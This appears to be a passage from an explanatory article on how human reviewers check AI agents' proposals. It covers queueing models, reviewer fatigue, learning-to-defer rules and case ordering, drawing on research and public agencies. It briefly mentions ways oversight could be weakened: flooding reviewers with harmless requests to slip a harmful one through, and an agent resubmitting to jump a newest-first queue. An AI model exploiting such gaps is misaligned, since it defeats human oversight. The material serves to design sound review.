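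*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second limit for half of the images. In 7% of the assessments, both with and without the time limit, a participant whose estimate alone had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

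The AI-induced errors were larger under time pressure, however, with final estimates off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without the limit. Across all images, participants also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had only ten seconds. There were only 19 AI-induced errors in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate change in their frequency. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, which may affect them differently from a countdown.

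*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that participants under time pressure were worse both at switching to the AI's answer when it was right and at keeping their own when the AI was wrong. However, a long review is not necessarily a careful one. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated for longer but tended to defer to wrong advice more often, although the increase in deference was only a trend.

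AI could also give reviewers more time by doing part of their work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested this with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. An AI system drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and the officials edited them. In a randomised trial on 200 old claims, the AI saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be chance. The officials worked a little faster on simple claims, but on complex ones the editing used up the time saved. Quality-control staff who didn't know which questions the AI had drafted saw no clear improvement. The trial didn't measure whether the final benefit decisions were correct.

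Another of the study's comparisons is more relevant to the effect of time. The same staff compared questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent on the same claims. They preferred the trial versions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. The officials in the trial may have written better questions because they had no backlog to clear. But Magesh and colleagues note that these officials may also have been more skilled than average, or taken more care because they were in a study.

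### How misses rise as reviews get shorter

To choose between a three-minute and a six-minute review, a company would need to know the miss rate at several review lengths, and none of these experiments measured that. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo assume a curve instead:

> p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p(r) is the chance that an error remains after r minutes of review. It starts at p₀ and never falls below p∞, because some errors don't show up in the material on the reviewer's screen. κ (kappa) measures how quickly the reviewer finds the rest. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because reviewers find the obvious errors early.

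Suppose an error always survives without review (p₀ = 1), one error in ten is impossible to spot (p∞ = 0.1), and κ is 0.5 per minute. Reviewers then miss 14.5% of errors when they spend six minutes per case and 30% when they spend three. Halving the time roughly doubles the share of errors they miss, but lets the same team review twice as many cases.

A team with enough hours to check every case for three minutes could instead check half of them for six. Checking every case catches 70% of all errors. Checking half catches 85.5% of the errors in that half and none of the others, so it catches more overall only if that half contains more than about 82% of the errors. The team therefore benefits from leaving half the cases unchecked only if it can tell risky cases from safe ones fairly well.

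That figure depends heavily on how quickly reviewers find errors. If κ is 0.2 per minute, the riskier half needs to contain only 65% of the errors. The curve also assumes that reviewers start finding errors immediately, but many reviews begin with opening documents and working out what the case is about. Suppose this takes two minutes and κ is 0.5 again. A three-minute review then leaves one minute for checking and catches 35% of errors, while a six-minute review leaves four and catches 78%. The team would therefore catch more errors by reviewing a random half of the cases for six minutes each (39% of all errors) than by reviewing every case for three. Cutting the preparation time, for example by putting the invoice and the matching order side by side, helps more than adding the same number of minutes to the review.

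### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo's model also gives the best length for each review when other cases are waiting. The reviewer glances at a case and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. A missed error costs K, and each minute of review costs θ (theta) because it delays everyone behind. To keep the formula simple, they assume here that a long enough review would catch every error. The expected loss after r minutes is then Kπe^(−κr), and another minute of review reduces it at a rate of κKπe^(−κr). Reviewing is worthwhile until this rate falls to θ, which gives

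> r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

If π is below θ/(κK), the reviewer should pass the case without checking it.

Suppose a missed error costs €200, delay costs €1 per minute of review and κ is still 0.5. The reviewer should skip cases with less than a 1% risk of error and spend 4.6 minutes on a case with a 10% risk. If the queue gets busier and the cost of delay rises to €4 a minute, the threshold rises to 4% and the reviewer should spend 1.8 minutes on the 10% case. The chance that an error remains in that case after review rises from 1% to 4%.

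In the model, the threshold for checking a draft, θ, depends on how busy the queue is, and risky cases make the queue busier because they take longer to review. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows with the same number of arrivals, one of which receives more risky AI drafts. In that workflow, θ rises from about 11% to 33%, so a reviewer would pass a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, even though more of the drafts are wrong.

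If this untested model is roughly right, telling busy reviewers to be more careful won't help much, because checking less is already the best they can do with the time they have. The company has to add reviewers or send them fewer cases. It also has to make sure reviewers weigh the full harm of an error. If it judges them by how many cases they finish, they will act as if errors did little harm and check less than they should.

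In the model, every extra minute of waiting is equally harmful, but under a hard time limit, waiting does harm only when it runs past the limit. Reviewers should therefore take as long as they need while the queue is short, and speed up only when waiting cases would otherwise expire.

Combining the miss curve with the waiting-time formulas shows when faster reviews catch more errors. Suppose seven reviewers receive 66 proposals an hour, software removes expired cases, and any error in an expired case counts as missed. With six-minute reviews, about 2.5% of cases expire and the team catches 83% of all errors. With five-minute reviews, almost nothing expires, but reviewers miss slightly more errors in the cases they review, so the team again catches about 83%. If arrivals rise to 84 an hour, six-minute reviews catch at most 71% of errors, because at least one case in six expires, while four-minute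 reviews catch about 78%. These figures depend on the assumed value of κ, so a company would have to measure its own reviewers before using them. They suggest that faster reviews can help an overloaded team but make little difference to one that is just keeping up.

### Tired reviewers

A reviewer can have enough minutes for each case and still get worse over the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that takes this into account when it decides whether a person or an AI should handle a case. Their simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then declines:

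> accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp[k(n − m)])

Here m is the number of cases after which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k is the steepness of the decline. With one of their settings and a session of 100 cases, the reviewer starts at 80% accuracy and peaks at 95% within the first few cases. Accuracy then falls to 91% after 25 cases, 72.5% after 50 and 54% after 75.

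FALCON tracks how many cases the reviewer has handled, so the same difficult case might go to a person early in the session and to the AI later. In tests on four image collections, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that sent the same share of cases to people but ignored fatigue. The general shape of its fatigue curve comes from psychological research, but the reviewers in the tests were simulated. They also don't recover until the next session, so the simulation can't show how long a break should be or how often reviewers should rotate.

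Turan simulated fatigue in the review of AI agents' actions. In the simulation, a language model rates the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deleting files or installing software, and escalates those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity of cases. Each further case lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A dangerous action gets through if the language model doesn't escalate it or if the tired reviewer approves it.

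| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two-thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The 125 actions are also mostly hard cases, and Turan labeled 83 of them dangerous, so the percentages aren't targets for ordinary work. A company whose agents rarely propose anything dangerous would presumably do best escalating a much smaller share of actions.

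Based on the miss curve alone, spreading the same hours over more cases always catches more errors if all cases are equally risky and reviewers never tire. Three minutes on every case catches 70% of errors, whereas six minutes on a random half catches 43%. In Turan's model, however, safety peaks below full escalation because every review makes the later ones worse. Whether this happens in a real queue depends on how fast reviewers tire, how long they need to get into each case and how much less risky the additional cases are. Turan proposes a study of fatigue in people who review agents' actions, which would settle how fast they tire. Fatigue also creates a security risk, since someone could flood reviewers with harmless requests to get a harmful one approved.

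### When errors are rare

A reviewer may also stop expecting errors. In visual searches such as baggage screening, people tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The experiments on AI advice reveal little about how strong this effect is in a review queue, because researchers usually include plenty of errors so that they have something to measure. In the pathology experiment, the AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. If an invoice agent makes one wrong proposal in 100, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors than they would in a test with many errors.

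Rare errors also make the approval rate for an agent's requests hard to interpret. If 1% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, which is close to the 100% approved by a reviewer who never reads them. It is similarly unclear whether the experienced Claude Code users who switched to automatic approval had grown tired of the prompts or learned which tasks the agent handles well.

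## Which AI decisions to send to a person

A team that checks half its cases thoroughly does better than one that hurries through them all only if it picks the right half. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that studies this choice. For each case, a rule determines whether the AI's answer stands or a person decides, and software improves the rule as reviewers' verdicts come in. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 to show how selective such a rule may have to be. The platform had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer.

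The oldest version of the rule, which dates to C. K. Chow's work in 1957, assigns a fixed cost to each human review. If six minutes of an employee's time cost €3 and a wrong proposal costs €100, the software sends a reviewer every proposal with more than a 3% chance of being wrong. This rule assumes that the reviewer answers at once.

### What one more case costs the queue

The €3 covers the reviewer's time but not the delay to other cases. When the invoice company's seven reviewers receive 60 proposals an hour, the average wait is 3.7 minutes, so an hour's cases wait about 220 minutes in total. At 66 an hour, the average wait is 12.5 minutes and the total is about 825. The six extra proposals therefore add about 600 minutes of waiting, or 100 minutes each. Each one waits only 12.5 minutes itself, and the rest is added to the waits of other cases. A rule with a fixed price doesn't count this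 added delay, so it keeps escalating even when the delay is large.

Social media platforms often use two fixed thresholds, according to Lykouris and Weng. Software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those that score below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that also accounts for the queue. The system estimates the harm from leaving a post to the software for as long as people will see it, and sends the post to reviewers only if that harm, suitably scaled, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting.

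In the simulation, posts arrived faster than reviewers could handle them even at full staffing, and staffing fell by more than three-quarters for a fifth of the time. The extra losses from rules that ignored the queue generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed visible, while those from the queue-aware rule stayed close to zero. One of the weaker rules adjusted to expected arrivals and planned staffing, so a good forecast did not make up for ignoring the actual queue.

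### The queue-aware rule

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts. The model answers each question 20 times. The software takes the most common answer and records the share of attempts that agree with it. Answers with the same level of agreement form a group, and h is the share of that group's answers that are right. If an error causes a loss of c, accepting an answer from the group has an expected loss of c × (1 − h).

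The software then calculates M(b), the marginal cost of escalating a case when b others are already in the queue. This is the price of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs from having one more case in the queue. Escalation is worthwhile when c × (1 − h) is greater than M(b), which means

> escalate if h < 1 − M(b)/c

Suppose an error costs €100. If the marginal cost of review is €2 when the queue is empty, the software escalates answers from any group that is less than 98% accurate. If the marginal cost rises to €12 when the queue is long, the threshold falls to 88%. A group of answers that is 90% accurate therefore goes to a reviewer when the queue is empty but takes effect unreviewed when it is long. If 50 such answers arrive while the queue is long, about five errors get through. Under this rule, skipping review is still the right choice, because each review would cost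 €12 and prevent €10 of expected harm.

Simple assumptions can produce those two marginal costs. Suppose a review costs €1, each full minute a case spends in the queue costs another €1, and a single reviewer has an even chance of finishing a case in any minute. If the queue is empty when the last case of the day arrives, that case spends an average of one full minute in it, so M is €2. If five cases are ahead of it, the average is 11 minutes and M is €12. M is higher earlier in the day because each case also delays those that arrive after it. The software accounts for these delays by working backwards. It starts with the cost of clearing whatever remains at the end of the day, finds the best choice in the last minute, then in the minute before that, and so on.

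The paper assigns the same cost to every error, but a company could set the cost of each error individually. If the marginal cost of a review is €12, a payment on which an error would cost €1,000 goes to a reviewer when the agent's accuracy on such payments is below 98.8%. If an error would cost only €20, the threshold falls to 40%.

A hard time limit requires a bigger change to this model, which assumes that waiting does steadily more harm but that a review is never too late. In the earlier example with seven reviewers, a case behind 16 others has a 42% chance of starting late. Escalating it can therefore prevent at most 58% of the expected harm, and may push another case past its limit. A company could multiply the expected harm from the error by the chance of a timely review, and include in M the harm from other cases that would expire because this one was escalated.

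### When reviewers are slow

Saketos and colleagues tested the rule on 8,792 school mathematics problems, 9,184 competition problems and 187,005 medical exam questions. Three small language models from Alibaba's Qwen family answered them, and the recorded correct answers stood in for the experts. Most of the tests set a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round in the queue, with one question arriving per round.

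The table shows one model's results on the medical questions. Each figure is a rule's extra cost over 50,000 questions, compared with an ideal rule that knows from the start how accurate each group of answers is. Both tested rules learn these accuracies in the same way, but the second uses the fixed cost of a review instead of M(b).

| Chance that the expert finishes a case in a round | Queue-aware rule | Same rule with a fixed price |
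|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

When the expert clears every case immediately, checking the queue makes no difference. With the slowest expert, the queue was full about half the time under the fixed-price rules, and the AI's answers then had to stand even when they were doubtful.

The queue-aware rule can't make up for slow reviewers, though. In a separate simulation, the AI alone was right about 68% of the time. With an expert who finished a case in every round, 99% of final answers were correct, and the average accuracy threshold was 87.5%. With an expert who finished a case in only 20% of rounds, 77% were correct, and the average threshold fell to 27%, which is low enough for the software to let through answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. In the *Queue & AI* model, reviewers who choose for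 themselves what to check also pass riskier drafts when the queue is busy, so handing the choice to software doesn't remove the problem.

These results also depend on the prices. When Saketos and colleagues set the price of a review above the price of an error, the software escalated nothing. This matched the ideal rule, with zero extra cost, but left about a third of the answers wrong. Whoever sets the price of an error therefore largely decides how many errors get through.

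### Learning only from reviewed cases

The software starts without knowing how accurate each group of answers is, and has to learn this from *labels*, which are reviewers' verdicts on whether the AI was right. Only escalated answers get labels, and only after waiting in the queue. The software therefore learns nothing about the answers it doesn't escalate, and learns more slowly when the queue is long.

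If the invoice agent is right on 80% of invoices from new suppliers, there is about an even chance that its first three reviewed proposals are all correct. Software that uses the plain average would then estimate its accuracy at 100% and stop escalating these invoices. Reviewers would provide no more labels, so the estimate would never change, and the agent would keep getting about one in five of these invoices wrong.

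Saketos and colleagues tested software that uses the plain average, running it 100 times on each of nine combinations of model and question set. In all nine, the runs that escalated least tended to have the highest extra costs. On one combination, the extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658, although every run used the same rule and drew on the same questions.

Their own method uses a cautious estimate instead, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the labels so far. It starts at zero, so the software escalates unfamiliar kinds of answers unless the queue makes this too expensive. If all n reviews in a group have found the AI right, the formula reduces to

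> cautious estimate = exp(−(ln T + ln ln T)/n)

where T is the number of rounds the system will run. With 100,000 rounds, three correct answers give an estimate of 1%, and 100 give 87%. To pass the 88% threshold in the earlier example, a group needs about 110 correct answers in a row, and to pass the 98% threshold it needs about 690. A single mistake raises these numbers.

That much caution uses up reviews on answers that were fine. A variant that becomes less cautious as reviewers check a larger share of a group had the lowest extra cost on eight of the nine combinations. Across all nine, its extra cost was about 25% to 71% of the original method's. If answers from a group keep arriving and nobody reviews them, the variant's estimate gradually falls until it starts sending them to reviewers again.

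Caution about accuracy may not be enough if reviewers also choose cases by queue length. Lykouris and Weng simulated two kinds of posts, one harmful half the time and the other 95% of the time. The first kind stayed visible ten times longer, so the software escalated more of them, and reviewers always worked on whichever kind had more posts waiting. Reviewers never reached a post of the second kind, so the software never learned to remove those posts. Lykouris and Weng propose a separate queue for posts whose labels would be most useful for training the software. It holds one post at a time, which reviewers take first.

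Both papers assume that the AI's accuracy on each kind of case stays constant, but an update can change it. For example, an update to an invoice agent could immediately make hundreds of old labels misleading.

### When the experts are wrong

The two papers also assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, escalating an answer prevents only 70% of the expected harm. In the example with an error cost of €100, the accuracy thresholds then fall from 98% and 88% to about 97% and 83%.

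Missed errors also distort the labels. If the AI is right 80% of the time, reviewers who catch 70% of its errors will record it as right 86% of the time. When the queue is long, the software will let these answers through, although their true accuracy is below even the reduced threshold. The cautious estimate protects against this only temporarily, because it rises toward the wrong figure as more of these labels accumulate. Automation bias and hurry both lead reviewers to accept wrong answers, so the labels will usually overstate the AI's accuracy. A company could have a second person check some of the labels before using them to set the threshold.

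### Other ways to respect capacity

A company can also give each reviewer a fixed share of the work. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best way to fill such shares is to give each task to whoever has the highest value of

> expected accuracy on this task − λ

where λ (lambda) is a "shadow price" that is higher for people or models in greater demand. Their software approximates it with a running counter. If a person's share is 10%, each task that person receives raises the counter by 0.9, and each task that goes elsewhere lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. The higher the counter, the larger the person's advantage on a task must be to receive it.

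This rule sends reviewers the cases where they would improve most on the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of one kind of case and a person on 62%, while on another kind the AI is right on 80% and the person on 98%. Reviewers should get the second kind, even though the AI is wrong twice as often on the first. A rule that assumes reviewers are always right would send them the first kind instead.

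This method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares in tests on tables, text and images, including one that paired a human annotator with a neural network. Everyone keeps receiving work, so the software keeps getting labels for everyone. But the shares are long-run averages, so a person with a 10% share can still receive a whole day's cases in one hour. Wu and colleagues also assume that the correct answer is available immediately after each decision.

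Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load, with separate limits for different risk levels. When work exceeds a limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A long queue then delays the agents' work, whereas under the queue-aware rule it lets more of that work through unchecked.

A total budget, such as 400 reviews a day, is easier to administer, but it doesn't control how long cases wait, because the software could use up the budget by noon or send 100 cases in ten minutes. Some research on budgets is about training the deferral rule instead. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a rule with less than 40% of the usual number of expert opinions without losing accuracy, but this doesn't limit how many cases the rule escalates once it is in use.

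*Learning When to Automate* (2026) adds the option of spending more on the AI before involving a person. In its model, spending more on computing makes a chatbot more likely to resolve a task, and unresolved tasks join a human queue. When that queue is long, extra computing may cost less than the delay. The software has to learn how effective the chatbot is and how fast people work on each type of task.

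### Escalating when no single answer is left

*Conformal abstention* sends a case to a person when a calibrated method doesn't narrow the possible answers to one. To use it, the invoice company would collect past invoices it knows are valid or forged, and record the probability the agent assigned to the true answer on each. It would then set a cut-off that 90% of the true answers pass. For a new invoice, the software keeps every answer that passes the cut-off. It acts on the answer if exactly one remains, and sends the invoice to a person if both "valid" and "forged" remain or neither does.

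As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the true answer will pass the cut-off at least 90% of the time on average. But the method can reach that average while failing on every rare case. If 1% of invoices are forged, for example, "forged" might never pass on a forged invoice. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 datasets in which one outcome was less common than the other. On average, the true answer passed for only 30.5% of the rarer cases. For failures of a truck component, which made up 1.7% of one dataset, the true answer passed less than 1% of the time with some models.

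Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome raised the average for rarer cases to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of all cases escalated from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version that also considered the consequences of errors reached 97.7% and escalated 71.9%. If the invoice agents made 160 proposals an hour, the three methods would escalate about 20, 61 and 115 of them. Seven reviewers can finish at most 70 an hour, so the third method would overload them and the second would leave little room for bursts.

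Singh and colleagues suggest lowering the 90% target until the escalations fit the available capacity. The company can then state what it has given up, for example by promising 85% instead of 90%, which it couldn't do with a risk threshold alone. However, the promise is weakest when the queue is busiest. It also requires enough examples of the rare outcome, and they recommend other calibration methods when there are fewer than 50.

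### Errors the AI is confident about

Most of these methods rely on signs that the AI may be wrong, such as disagreement between its answers or a low probability. But a model that has learned something false can repeat it 20 times out of 20. On the medical questions in Saketos and colleagues' tests, one model's unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time, and another's only 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement. These error rates don't apply to current models, which are far stronger, but any model that makes consistent mistakes can have the same problem.

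Software can learn from labels that unanimous answers are right 79% of the time, which solves part of this problem. In these tests, it did much better than software that treated the agreement score as the probability that an answer was right. But it still can't identify which unanimous answers are wrong, so at any given queue length it has to escalate all of them or none. With the prices in the main tests, the ideal rule never escalates a group of answers that is more than about 69% accurate, so it would let every unanimous answer from the first model stand, including the 21% that were wrong.

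One remedy is to send certain kinds of action to a person however confident the AI is. Reid and colleagues would always send high-impact, irreversible, external and novel actions to a person, along with those where confidence is low. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions. The invoice company could require an employee to approve every payment to a new bank account, so a convincing forgery would reach someone even if the agent didn't detect it. Ordinary software should identify these cases from facts such as the account number. If the agent decides which payments are unusual, the mistake that makes it trust a forgery can also keep the forgery out of the queue.

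Rules of this kind cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. The company can also escalate a small random share of the remaining proposals, which gives the software labels for groups it would otherwise stop checking. If the agent makes 1,000 routine proposals a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the software escalates ten a day at random, it takes about a month to reach a 95% chance that at least one wrong proposal has been escalated. Random escalation reveals common errors much sooner than rare ones, but it stops very few errors and delays the actions it selects.

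Random escalation may be an inefficient way to learn while the AI stays the same. In Saketos and colleagues' tests, a rival method that escalated some decisions at random had higher extra costs than the cautious estimate, though it also differed in other ways. Random escalation is more useful when the AI or its inputs change, because it keeps producing labels for groups whose decisions the software would otherwise accept without review.

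Both kinds of mandatory escalation take up reviewer time that the queue-aware rule can't free when the queue gets long. If the company's reviewers can handle 60 cases an hour within the time limit, and 20 of them are payments to new accounts, that leaves room for 40 cases from the risk threshold and the random share combined. If payments to new accounts alone reached 70 an hour, changing the threshold couldn't help, and the company would have to add reviewers or limit those payments.

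## In what order to review the cases

The order in which reviewers open escalated proposals determines which ones wait longer and how many miss the 15-minute limit. If reviewers choose the order without considering how long each review will take, it doesn't change the average wait, because they get through the same work in any order. With seven reviewers and 66 proposals an hour, the average stays at 12.5 minutes.

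### Oldest first or newest first

Taking the oldest case first keeps waits as even as possible. This works well when cases are about equally urgent and reviewers have spare capacity, but it works badly under overload. If 84 proposals arrive each hour and seven reviewers can together finish only 70, the backlog grows until every case passes its time limit before a reviewer reaches it, too late for the review to affect the outcome.

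When reviewers take the newest case first, they start most cases almost at once, but a few move to the back of the queue as new ones arrive. The table shows the share of proposals in the running example that no reviewer starts within 15 minutes under each rule, using the same assumptions as Erlang's formula.

| Proposals per hour | What happens to expired proposals | Oldest first | Newest first |
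|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | They stay in the queue | 31% | 9% |
| 66 | Software removes them | 2.5% | 7% |
| 84 | They stay in the queue | Nearly all | 22% |
| 84 | Software removes them | 17% | 19% |

If expired proposals stay in the queue, reviewers meet the time limit far more often with newest first than with oldest first. But at 66 proposals an hour, the 9% that they start late under newest first wait about two hours on average. If software removes expired proposals, oldest first does better, because under newest first some cases expire while reviewers work on others that had more time left. Newest first may still be better under overload if harm builds up while cases wait. At 84 proposals an hour with removal, the cases that reviewers reach have waited about 11 minutes under oldest first and less than two under newest first.

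Reviewing the newest cases first also rewards resubmission. An agent can move its proposal back to the top of the queue by withdrawing and resubmitting it, unless the software keeps the original arrival time.

American asylum offices have used both orders. They took the newest applications first from 1995 until December 2014, when they switched to oldest first, according to CLINIC's *Asylum office updates scheduling procedures*. In January 2018 they switched back. *Affirmative Asylum Interview Scheduling*, from US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs the offices, explains the return to newest first. Applicants can get permission to work while their cases are pending, so a long queue attracts people with weak claims who mainly want the permit. A quick interview removes that incentive. The offices give first priority to rescheduled interviews, then to applications no more than 21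 days old, then to all others from newest to oldest.

The agency reported that new applications fell by about 30% after the change. It had earlier reported that six of its ten interview locations were keeping up with new filings. Both figures come from answers published by AILA, an association of immigration lawyers. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new case order from the effects of other changes in immigration policy that year. But if the new order caused even part of the fall, it reduced the arrival rate, which the queueing formulas treat as fixed. A 30% drop would reduce arrivals in the overloaded invoice queue from 84 proposals an hour to 59, which seven reviewers can handle.

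This deterrent works only on those who gain from a delay. A forger gains from one if the company pays every invoice that nobody has reviewed in time, but an invoice agent gains nothing.

The policy disadvantaged people already in the queue. Murray objected in *USCIS Changes to Asylum Interview Scheduling Allows Long-Pending Cases to Languish* (2018) that new applicants would be interviewed before people who had waited for months or years. By the end of fiscal 2023, more than 786,000 applications had been pending for over 180 days, according to the inspector general's findings in LexisNexis' *USCIS Faces Challenges Meeting Statutory Timelines and Reducing Its Backlog* (2024). In a sworn declaration in July 2024, the head of the asylum division put the backlog at 1,252,235 cases (LexisNexis, *USCIS Affirmative Asylum Case Backlog*, 2024).

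Most of that backlog had causes other than the order of interviews. The inspector general blamed insufficient funding, staffing and planning. In *Kurt v. Mayorkas* (2024), a federal court in northern California pointed to a surge of applications and border crossings without a matching increase in funding from Congress. Because of the shortage, interviewing the newest applicants first left older applications waiting until offices had spare capacity, and for years they had little. In March 2024 USCIS assigned some officers to work through the backlog starting with the oldest cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces last in first out processing for affirmative asylum interviews*.

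### Earliest deadline first

If every proposal has the same 15-minute limit, reviewing the oldest case first is the same as reviewing the one closest to expiring. The two rules differ when limits vary, for example when one payment leaves at noon and another at five. Reviewing the earliest deadline first is then the better rule, because if one reviewer can finish all the waiting cases on time in some order, deadline order will also work. Cases with distant deadlines wait longest, which does no harm as long as reviewers reach them in time.

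Under overload, reviewing cases in deadline order can make every case late. Suppose one reviewer needs six minutes per case and six cases are waiting, due in 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 and 35 minutes. In deadline order, the reviewer finishes the first case after six minutes and the second after 12, and all six are a minute late. If the reviewer skips the first case, each of the other five is done five minutes early. Deadline order fails here because the reviewer always takes the case with the least time left, which under overload is often one that can no longer be finished on time.

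To solve this, the software has to remove cases that a reviewer can no longer finish in time, not just expired ones, because each case in the example is still live when the reviewer opens it. A method that J. Michael Moore published in 1968 does this for a single reviewer. It plans the cases in deadline order, and whenever one would finish late, it drops the longest review planned so far. This gets as many cases as possible reviewed on time, but it treats a €50 payment the same as a €50,000 one.

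The Board of Veterans' Appeals has different time targets for different cases and has been unable to meet them. Veterans choose one of three queues, called dockets. The Board aims to decide within 365 days if it reviews only the existing record, 550 if the veteran submits new evidence and 730 if the veteran wants a hearing. Through the third quarter of fiscal 2024, cases on the existing record took 866 days on average, 501 over the target, and cases with hearings took 1,089, or 359 over, according to Hennings. The Board also missed the 550-day target. The existing-record docket has since come closer to its target.

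A shorter target speeds up a docket only if the Board also gives it more of the judges' time. Letting people choose their own queue doesn't sort cases by merit or urgency. In fiscal 2025, the Board granted, at least in part, 40% of appeals on the hearing docket and 34% of those on the existing record. Hennings attributes the difference mainly to which veterans ask for hearings, so many people with strong cases may be choosing the slowest queue.

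### Most harm prevented per minute of review

None of these rules considers how much a wrong decision would cost. Suppose each minute of waiting costs €6 for proposal A and €4 for proposal B. Reviewing A takes 12 minutes and reviewing B takes four. If A goes first, B waits 12 minutes at a cost of €48. If B goes first, A waits four minutes at a cost of €24. B should therefore go first, although delaying A costs more per minute. In general, the total cost of waiting is lowest if reviewers take the case with the highest value of

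> cost per minute of waiting ÷ expected minutes of review

Operations researchers call this the *cμ rule*, where c is the cost of waiting and μ is the service rate.

When a hard limit leaves too little time for every case, reviewers can choose among them with a similar ratio, which divides the harm a timely review would prevent, rather than the cost of waiting, by the time the review takes. Suppose a reviewer has 12 minutes before four proposals expire. Reviewing one of them takes all 12 minutes and would prevent €60 of expected harm, or €5 per minute. The other three take four minutes each and would prevent €30 each, or €7.50 per minute. Reviewing the three short ones therefore prevents €90 of expected harm instead of €60.

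Low-value cases and long, complicated ones wait longest under this rule, and if overload is steady, some of them never reach a reviewer. The ratio also ignores deadlines. A proposal worth €10 per minute that expires in an hour would be reviewed before one worth €8 per minute that expires in five minutes, although the reviewer could have handled both by starting with the second. It is better to schedule cases in deadline order when there is time for all of them, and to use the ratio to decide which to drop when there isn't. Both methods depend on estimates of harm, which, as with mandatory escalation, shouldn't come from the AI under review.

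The US Social Security Administration puts some disability claims ahead of others on a similar principle. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho et al., 2022) describes the agency's Quick Disability Determinations process, which uses a predictive model to find claims involving impairments that usually qualify. A separate scheme, Compassionate Allowances, selects claims whose diagnosis is on a list of severe conditions, such as pancreatic cancer. Both parts of the ratio favor these claims, because the applicant needs the money soon and an official can decide quickly. Delay can do serious harm in this system, where nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on an appeal.

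The agency also built a model for claims waiting for a hearing. It estimated each claim's chance of success from data already in the case-management system, and staff generally worked first on the claims most likely to succeed. They did not show the predictions to the people deciding the claims, to avoid influencing the outcome. An AI review queue could also hide its risk scores from reviewers.

Officials told Glaze and colleagues that the hearings model predicted too many awards. It predicted them in 10% of cases, while the fully favourable rate averaged 2.5 to 3%. On those figures, at least seven in ten of the claims it moved forward would not have ended in a fully favourable award. The officials still found the model useful for bringing likely awards forward, but the chapter doesn't report how much time any of these fast tracks saved or how much longer other claimants waited.

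Order can also affect how long reviews take. In another trial, the agency grouped appeals with similar issues into small batches so that staff didn't have to look up the same rules repeatedly. The trial ran only for a limited time, but it appeared to reduce processing time and rework. A company could batch invoices from the same supplier, as long as no proposal expires while waiting for its batch.

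### What a priority flag does to the other cases

Most triage systems are simpler than a full ranking by harm. Software flags some cases as urgent, and reviewers take those first and the rest in order of arrival. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, use the standard waiting-time formulas for a single radiologist with several priority classes. For several reviewers with two classes and the same average review time for both, the formulas become

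> average wait, flagged = R / (1 − ρ₁)
>
> average wait, unflagged = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is total utilisation and ρ₁ is the part that comes from flagged cases. R is the average time from a case's arrival until a reviewer first comes free, counted as zero if someone is already idle. It equals C/(cμ), where C is the Erlang C probability and cμ is the number of cases the whole team can finish per hour. Reviewers finish their current case before they take a flagged one.

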